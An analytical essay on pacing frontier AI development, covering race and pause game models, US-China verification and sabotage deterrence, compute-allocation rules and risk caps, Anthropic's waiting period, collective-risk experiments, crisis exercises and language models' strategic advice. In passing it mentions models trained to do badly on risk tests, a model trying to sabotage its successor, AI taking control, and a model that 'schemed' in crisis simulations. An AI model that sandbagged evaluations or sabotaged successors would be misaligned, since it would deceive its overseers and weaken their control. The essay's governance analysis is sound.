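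*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why two governments facing such odds might not hold back without an agreement. Its model is a preemption game, in which the players choose when to act and the first to act takes most of the prize.

Suppose the first country to deploy AGI gains 10 if it works and the other gains nothing, but deployment has a 30% chance of causing a disaster in which each loses 50. A country that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50, or −8. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −15. So the country deploys, even though it expects a loss. If each would lose 500 in a disaster instead, the two figures become −143 and −150. Deploying first is still better by 7, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever country deploys first.

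Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger, because deployment becomes a net loss in more situations while the incentive to go first stays the same. He concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race, because the reward for winning would be unchanged.

The result depends on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither country deploys, both get 0, which is better than −8, so the game is a stag hunt. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that a rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can settle on restraint if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

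A country's best choice also depends on whether joining the race adds to the danger. In the example, the chance of disaster is 30% whoever deploys. If a country's own deployment raised it above about 42%, that country would do better to let its rival go first. If a disaster meant a loss of 500, that threshold would fall to about 31%. A worse disaster therefore does deter a country that thinks its own haste makes disaster more likely. Tan's model best describes governments that regard the danger as fixed and their rival as unstoppable, and an agreement has to change at least one of those beliefs.

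### An agreement that runs out of time

*Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes an agreement between the United States and China. In its scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training runs take place only in audited data centres, and research is open to scrutiny.

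Gan asks how long a pause of this kind could last if either side might cheat. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its programme and each country gets 1.0, as in any race. Once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, cheating yields an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping to the pause.

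Keeping the chance at 32% gets harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep their models frozen but continue to acquire chips, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster and inspectors have less time to find it. The inspectors then have to search harder, which costs more. The agreement fails when a country would be better off racing than paying its share of the monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country, after monitoring costs | Value of racing |
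|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The values cross at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. The crossing would come earlier, at month 10.9, with either a two-month delay in restarting or compute that doubled every three months instead of every six.

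When the agreement ends also depends on how much the follower relies on copying. With a ninefold difference in compute, the follower's own research would run at about a third of the leader's speed. Gan's results for slower and faster followers suggest that the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. A country six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start without cheaper monitoring.

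Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. His pause also begins at the start of the takeoff, while Plan A's comes much later. A five-year pause would still have to solve the problem in his example. One solution is for the parties to freeze their stock of chips as well, so that the catch-up time stops shrinking.

The example may also overstate the danger of cheating because it assumes that a brief advantage in capability is valuable in itself. In the calibration, even if a follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end, the leader would still complete the takeoff first, at month 39.6.

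### Making the agreement hold

Mutual verification works by giving each country time to respond if the other cheats. Gan argues that inspections need not catch every secret programme, because a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable. That may not reassure a government, since a rival that cheated at that threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. To hold the chance of success to 10%, monitoring in the example would cost each country about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. Meeting that standard would require much cheaper inspection methods. Even then, the countries would be in a stag hunt, where each does best to cooperate only if the other does, so both might still race.

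The threat to restart the race if a rival cheats must also be credible. When Gan replaces his illustrative risks with the much higher ones from the AI Futures scenario, the leader would rather let a rival cheat than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe. A rival that knew this would not fear being caught. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the danger is very high, the first months of a pause therefore need some other protection.

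The threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing ahead. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would disable the project, by covert cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. If every state expected this, none would try. This approach requires no treaty or trust, and a country can respond without restarting its own dangerous research. Sabotage also increases the penalty for getting caught. If a country caught cheating in Gan's example ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating.

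The main objection is that threatening sabotage could start a war. A government might misjudge what a rival's data centre is doing, or strike early because it fears it will soon be too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that rivals already have the means and the motive for sabotage, so the practical task is to make the situation more stable. They suggest states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside. The last suggestion is a form of verification, so states that relied on sabotage instead of a treaty would still need to know what their rivals were doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that deterrence may be temporary, because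 new technology can make a project harder to find or attack.

An agreement can also reduce what a country gains by breaking it. Tan thinks verification slows a race during development but leaves it unstable near the end, when a final secret sprint could win everything, so he proposes that the winner share its gains. In the AGI example above, if the first country to deploy had to hand over half of its gain, both would expect −11.5 whoever went first, and neither would have a reason to hurry. A much smaller share may be enough when monitoring is also in place. In Gan's example, if a country that cheated successfully had to give up 10% of the value of strategic control, the agreement would need a catch-up time of only about 4.1 months instead of 6.9. Giving up 22% would remove the temptation to cheat altogether.

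But a country that had won decisive power could refuse to share the benefits. The countries could instead transfer benefits before either wins, for example by giving each a stake in the other's AI companies. Sharing the technology itself, however, would make them more equal in capability, and in Gan's model equally capable countries have less time to respond to a secret advance. If a breakout between them became decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would last until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9. Sharing income would not have this effect, and sharing safety work would lengthen the agreement. If the follower matched the leader's safety research during the pause, cooperation would become less risky for both, and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

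## Rules for a common pace, compared by simulation

An agreement on pace has to specify something that companies can limit and outsiders can observe. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four options to the US government: a pause in capability research, minimum shares of compute for other uses, a delay before companies may use new models for AI research, and a cap on estimated risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, added one variant each of the pause and the minimum shares, and simulated all six rules. The simulation uses the same scenario as his race model, an 18-month takeoff with a 75% probability of catastrophe if companies go at full speed.

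### What each rule limits

At full speed, the company in Gan's model uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

| Rule | What it limits | What auditors must see | How a company could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Capability research gets what is left after minimum shares for customers and safety research, for example 70% and 25% | How the company uses its compute | Label capability research as safety work, or buy back training data that a customer made with its models |
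| Safety floor | Safety research gets a minimum share at customers' expense, and capability research continues as before | How the company uses its compute | Label capability research as safety work |
| Pause, all compute to customers | Capability and safety research both stop | That no compute trains or improves models | Stockpile training data for the day the pause ends |
| Pause with safety research | Capability research stops and safety research gets its compute | That the safety compute really goes to safety | Choose safety projects that also make models more capable |
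| Lag on research models | AI research may use only older models, for example those at least nine months old | Which models do AI research | Describe research with a new model as testing or monitoring |
| Risk cap | The estimated risk of catastrophe each month | The risk itself, as assessors judge it | Train models to do badly on tests, or press assessors for a low estimate |

To counter false labels, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their production code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore allow some redactions and start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused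 all of it. It would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

Unaudited compute threatens almost every rule. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company with hidden chips could break even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a lag. As a first step, Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports.

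### Capping the risk itself

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the AI Futures Project's ideal regime, several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company will create over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. That is loose by the standards of aviation, where the American regulator tolerates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

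This rule is attractive because, unlike a fixed share of compute, it would let a company move faster by becoming safer. That would give the company a reason to choose safer but less efficient training methods, to pay for better monitoring, and to withdraw a model that tried to sabotage its successor.

The project suggests that such a regime could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It gives these numbers only "for the sake of example", not as simulation results. Gan uses them as inputs and, as in his race model, assumes that safety research is just productive enough for a year's pause at the start to lower the probability to 40%. A month of research at the usual 5% share therefore removes 8.3% of all later danger.

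In Gan's simulation, the cap itself lowers the probability only to about 65%, because it takes effect late. The limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and a company at full speed doesn't reach it until month 13. About three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, and the cap keeps the company at that stage for much longer.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, Westover (2026) compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on contested judgements while companies pressed them to approve, so development could continue much as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover would instead start with a blunt rule,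 such as a six-month lag or a limit on research compute, and develop the science of risk assessment in the meantime.

### How the rules compare

To compare the rules fairly, Gan adjusts each one until the most delayed capability arrives 12 months late. In the main scenario this means a lag of 21 months, or floors that leave 7.7% of compute for capability research. The safety floor causes no delay. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under three assumptions about safety research.

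| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Productivity triples as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% | 12% |
| Pause with safety research | 20% | 54% | 20% |
| Safety floor | 46% | 68% | 39% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% | 62% |
| Risk cap | 65% | Over 99% | 10% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 56% |

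Compute floors and the pause with safety research do well in the main scenario because they move compute into safety early, when the models are not yet very dangerous, and what researchers learn protects every later model. The lag and the cap mostly take effect late.

If safety research becomes more productive as models improve, the risk cap moves from fifth place to first. It also comes first if safety research benefits from the growth of compute, with a probability of 1% against 4% for compute floors. The AI Futures Project wants to slow down late for much the same reason, since more capable models could help with safety research. But if safety research is weak, the cap and the lag are worse than having no rule.

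Even compute floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by about five percentage points if nothing were learned from safety research. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by almost five points, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the dangerous stages more quickly. This result assumes that each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, the compute left unused during a pause could cause the pause to raise the probability of catastrophe instead.

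Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. This is a reason to prefer compute floors and the pause with safety research, which lower the probability by at least 15 percentage points in all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tests.

The rules differ less in how much customers lose. Gan doesn't report this loss for each rule, but he gives a formula in which services are worth more when customers get more compute or better models. Applied to the main scenario, the formula implies that customers would lose about 2% of the value of five years' services under the risk cap, about 2.5% under either of the two pauses, a little over 3% under compute floors, and about 4% under the lag. They would lose under 1% with a safety floor of 25%. Compute floors delay better models but raise customers' share of compute from 45% to 67%, which makes up for part of the loss.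 The five-year losses look small because services are far more valuable after the takeoff. Over the first two years, customers would lose roughly 20% to 35% under the rules that cause a delay and about 11% under the safety floor.

### Promising a limit on both risk and delay

Rules that fix how a company divides its compute make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A risk cap makes the risk predictable, but the delay then depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same cap would cause a delay of 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, 52 months. A government that fears a foreign rival could not accept delays that long.

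Gan therefore asks when a government could promise both the cap and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any safety research, the last model of the takeoff would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all the company's compute, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need about 17 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

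One plan works if the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it, and the rest can go to safety. In the worst case the plan allows for, the probability of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of five years' services. If better evidence let the government rule out productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1%.

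Starting with safety research is not always best. If later research were three times as productive and half of the early knowledge became useless, the best time for a one-year pause would be month 9. Even then, waiting until month 9 would lower the probability of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at once.

### What extra safety compute buys

A company could also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. If the company spent most of the extra compute early, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk were lower. Also cutting capability research would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point for the same loss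 of services. Compute floors reduce the risk much more, but they make customers wait a year for better models, which is a far greater loss for them.

Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5% to 100% makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast.

The compute could come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers then wait longer for the finished model and for the compute used to develop it. In Gan's baseline, customers lose less if the compute comes from them. The opposite is true when capability research uses more than about 64% of compute. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to purposes other than paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come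 from capability research.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose such a shift in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement) by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more durable arrangement. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows development immediately and the lag has more effect later.

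### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic has so far taken much smaller steps. Amodei's second essay, published in November 2026, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

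Amodei favours pacing development by holding back models that reach certain capabilities until safety and security have improved to match. This is closer to a safety-case regime than to compute floors, so Westover's objections apply to it. The speed limit is a short version of the lag. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the period. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human involvement but still allow routine uses of AI in research.

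Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

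The AI Futures Project has modelled these steps, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median delays, which are very uncertain:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

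The six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. If Anthropic is six model generations away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control, waiting 14 days per generation would delay that point by 84 days, and Häggström suspects that fewer than six generations remain. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that its competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

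Häggström's calculation probably overstates the policy's benefit, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait, when researchers could carry on with older models. Applied to a 90-day wait, the same calculation gives a gain of about 18 months over six generations, several times Lifland's estimate. Both men conclude that the wait is too short, but they disagree about its value. Lifland calls 14 days "non-negligible" and supports the experiment partly because it gives a company practice in pacing. He would make the wait longer, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

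The case for starting small depends more on what companies and regulators would learn than on the days gained. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that no one yet knows what pacing means in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody develops workable rules now. Before much depends on the answer, a trial can show whether auditors can tell AI research from other uses of a model. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting all its options, beginning with a safety share of 5% to 20%. It also warns against waiting until AI can fully automate coding, because by the time everyone agrees that it can, models may have passed more dangerous milestones.

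A lag also has a political advantage. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it, because it causes little delay if AI speeds up research only slightly. Restraint that sets a company back now may also be more convincing to rivals than a promise to stop later, as Westover argues. By that standard, a 14-day wait is weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to slow down, because it sets the company back so little.

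## Laboratory experiments and crisis exercises

The models above describe what companies and governments would do if they calculated their own advantage correctly. Researchers have also tested what people actually do in small versions of the dilemma, with real money at stake. Most of this research is about climate agreements, in which each country must pay its share to avoid a loss that would affect everyone.

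### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put participants in groups of six, gave each person €40, and asked each group to raise €120 over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its members had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

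The groups facing a 10% risk had good reason not to pay. A player who gave a fair share kept €20 for certain, while members of a group that paid nothing would keep €36 on average. At a 90% risk, members of such a group would keep only €4 on average, yet half the groups still missed the target. People respond to the size of a danger, but even a large danger that everyone knows about does not always make them cooperate.

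In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play in groups of ten and varied what they knew about the danger. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

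In some groups the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20. In others the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, which the players learned only after they had paid.

| What players knew in advance | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought | Players who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and size of loss | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
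| Size of loss only | 0 of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 | 75% |

The prices explain the difference. If all ten players plan to buy 15 chips each and the threshold is known to be 150, a player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 but triggers the loss of €15, so everyone has a reason to buy all 15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one chip fewer still saves €1 but raises the risk of the loss by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. Each player is therefore better off cutting back, even though doing so costs the group €2, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

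Players who did not know the threshold promised almost 16 chips each, slightly more than the others' 14 to 15, and then bought about half as many. Pledges were therefore a poor guide to behaviour when players gained by breaking them. Talking may mainly help people who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, another collective-risk experiment, found that sharing feelings and expectations improved results but did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

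AI developers are closer to the groups that failed, because nobody knows which capability would make a model catastrophically dangerous. The experiment suggests that finding where the danger begins would help cooperation more than proving how bad it could be. Even a rough estimate could be enough. By the arithmetic above, buying enough chips to be safe would be in each player's own interest if the range were no wider than about 16 chips, instead of 100. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that know a threshold exists, but not where, cooperate more than groups facing only gradual damage.

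Companies and governments could also agree on a limit of their own, such as a ceiling on training compute. It would not have the same effect by itself, because slightly exceeding it would not cause a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that add a penalty, for example by restricting trade with countries that don't join.

### One commitment instead of separate pledges

The way people negotiate also affects how much they cooperate. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, had 500 participants in Munich play in groups of four. Everyone gained when someone invested in a common project, but investors got back less than they put in. In the main experiment, the players also had different budgets and gained different amounts from the project. They could join a negotiation or stay out, and those who joined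 used one of three procedures:

- Each player chose an individual pledge, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement.
- The players negotiated a package that set a separate amount for each of them, which took effect only if all of them accepted it.
- Each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined.

The last procedure is a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only if a stated event occurs or if others make the same promise. In a group of four where each player gets back 0.4 for every 1 that anyone invests, a player who raises an individual pledge by 1 invests 1 more and gets back 0.4. But if everyone must invest at least the lowest of the four proposals, the player who made that proposal can raise it by 1 and get back 1.6, because all four then invest 1 more. Proposing a high minimum is also safe, because nobody has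 to invest more than the lowest proposal.

The table gives average investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Binding agreement | Non-binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored package | 48% | 34% |
| One common minimum | 83% | 52% |

The common minimum did better even without enforcement, and enforcement improved its results more than those of the other procedures. Tailored packages failed mostly because players could not agree on one. Only 43% of those negotiations succeeded, although the successful ones secured 87% of the ideal amount. When all four players had the same budget and the same gains, equal shares were an obvious solution, and tailored packages did as well as a common minimum. A single number therefore helps by avoiding an argument about who should do more. That argument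 could be long between American and Chinese companies, because their leads and supplies of compute differ.

In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) tested the idea in simulated international talks. Schmidt and Ockenfels count it among several less controlled studies whose findings are consistent with their own.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. One reluctant participant can lower the minimum for everyone, so Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a club of willing major players and using rewards and penalties to bring in others. The method also works less well in small groups. With only two participants, the player in the example would get back 0.8 for each 1 invested, and so would prefer a minimum of zero. If the United States and China alone agreed on a common limit, each would have an incentive to make it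 strict only if its own restraint returned to it more than half of what it gave up.

### Two players in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize for getting ahead of the others, which these experiments lacked. A simplified version of its game appeared earlier. The 340 people who completed it were recruited online and played in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, far more than anyone was likely to earn from the rounds.

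Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For a player who made the unsafe choice in every round, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk in general would choose it less often. Neither prediction held, and players often chose unsafe development even at 90%.

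The first result is less surprising given that the game is a stag hunt in both the 60% and 90% versions. The researchers later added the 10% version, in which racing is advantageous, and players played somewhat less safely in it than in the other two.

The rival's previous move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival made an unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who started with an unsafe move also tended to be less safe later. This fits the idea that companies neglect safety because they see others doing so, and it suggests that the opening moves of a race matter.

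The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing on new players. The link with the rival's last move also weakens, and narrowly misses statistical significance, when the analysis accounts for some pairs being less safe overall.

The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker still. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate is only just statistically significant. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly less safe than those who were behind, perhaps because they had got ahead by making unsafe moves. The experiment provides better evidence that recklessness spreads from one player to another than that players who are behind are more reckless.

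Players in this game could not make agreements, inspect a rival's plans or punish a breach. The researchers propose testing monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns next.

### What small stakes can show

A session of Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment lasted about 90 minutes and paid about €20. The groups differed only in their rules, so the experiment can show that changing the rules changes behaviour. It also shows that people do not simply follow their narrow self-interest, which would have led to no investment in the non-binding version. But with stakes this small, it cannot show how large the effect would be for a chief executive who answers to shareholders or a president who fears losing a war. Real leaders have more to gain from winning and more to lose from a catastrophe, and no experiment indicates which would weigh more.

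Short games may understate cooperation. Schmidt and Ockenfels reshuffled their groups after every round, so players could not retaliate against someone who had let them down. AI companies deal with the same few rivals for years, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models the threat of retaliation sustains pacing. But the games also made cooperation easier than it is for companies and governments, which can hide a training run, because players eventually saw exactly what everyone had contributed.

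### Officials in a simulated crisis

Crisis exercises are more realistic than laboratory experiments but less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the AI race, teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong incentives to compete. Teams often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they are not a reliable measure of how often teams cooperate.

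RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs the largest documented series of AI crisis exercises. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players per run. Players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes how 119 players, including senior government officials, responded to a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus.

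*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to pacing. In six runs, participants advised the American president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support.

Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants who expected whoever developed AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues report no vote counts, so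 readers cannot tell which view was more common.

The payoff tables predict this disagreement. The exercise also suggests that officials may have to choose a side within days, based on technical claims they cannot check. Participants therefore wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether a system was AGI and whether its advantage would last. No team played China, so these runs cannot show whether China would have accepted or exploited an American offer of restraint.

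RAND's European exercises suggest that a crisis is a bad time to start negotiating. In Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants needed international cooperation to deal with models and risks that crossed borders, but the talks were too slow. Governments also depended on whatever information the developer chose to give them. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players who faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents similarly wanted technical capabilities, resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before any such attack. If real crises unfold in the same way, governments could respond to a warning sign by activating a slowdown they had already agreed on, but would probably not have time to design one.

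### Language models as advisers

Officials facing such a decision may ask an AI model for advice, and *GT-HarmBench* gives some indication of what that advice would be. It tested 15 language models on 1,535 short scenarios, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

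Overall, the models chose the action that was best for both sides combined 61% of the time, but they differed enormously:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, even though cooperation can serve a player's own interest only in the stag hunt. A model's advice may therefore reflect its general inclination more than the strategic situation. Two governments that consulted different models could receive opposite recommendations about the same problem.

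The models' choices also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the scenarios, the models chose the option that was best for both sides about 11 percentage points less often on average. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the selfish option about 91% of the time. An official who presents a decision about AI to a model as a payoff table may therefore get more competitive advice than one who describes what is at stake.

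These models are older than the ones officials would consult at the end of 2026, and the study found no clear relation between capability and cooperation that would help predict how newer models would behave. It also tested single decisions, while a crisis involves a series of moves. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran models through simulated nuclear crises and also found distinct styles. Claude managed escalation much as skilled human leaders do, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed.

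*GT-HarmBench* also tried adding institutions to the scenarios, such as messages between the players, binding contracts, penalties and payments. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of good choices from 62% to 93%. The models were simply told that the mediator was trustworthy, whereas a real mediator would have to convince both governments of that.

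Some of these additions were harmful in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The models crashed 6% of the time without any additions, but 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

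## Precedents from other dangerous technologies

Scientists, companies and governments have faced choices similar to those in the experiments, with far more at stake than a few euros, and some of them managed to coordinate and hold back. The table compares eight attempts.

| Attempt | Who convened it | What it limited | How anyone checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists, through the US National Academy of Sciences | Two kinds of genetic experiment | Nobody inspected | Held until safety rules replaced it |
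| Pause on H5N1 research, 2012 | Leading flu researchers | Experiments that help the virus spread between mammals | Nobody inspected | Held for a year, then ended without a common rule |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | UN Environment Programme | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports of production and trade | Held, and members tightened it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | UN Atomic Energy Commission | All dangerous nuclear work | An international owner and inspectors, on paper | Never took effect |
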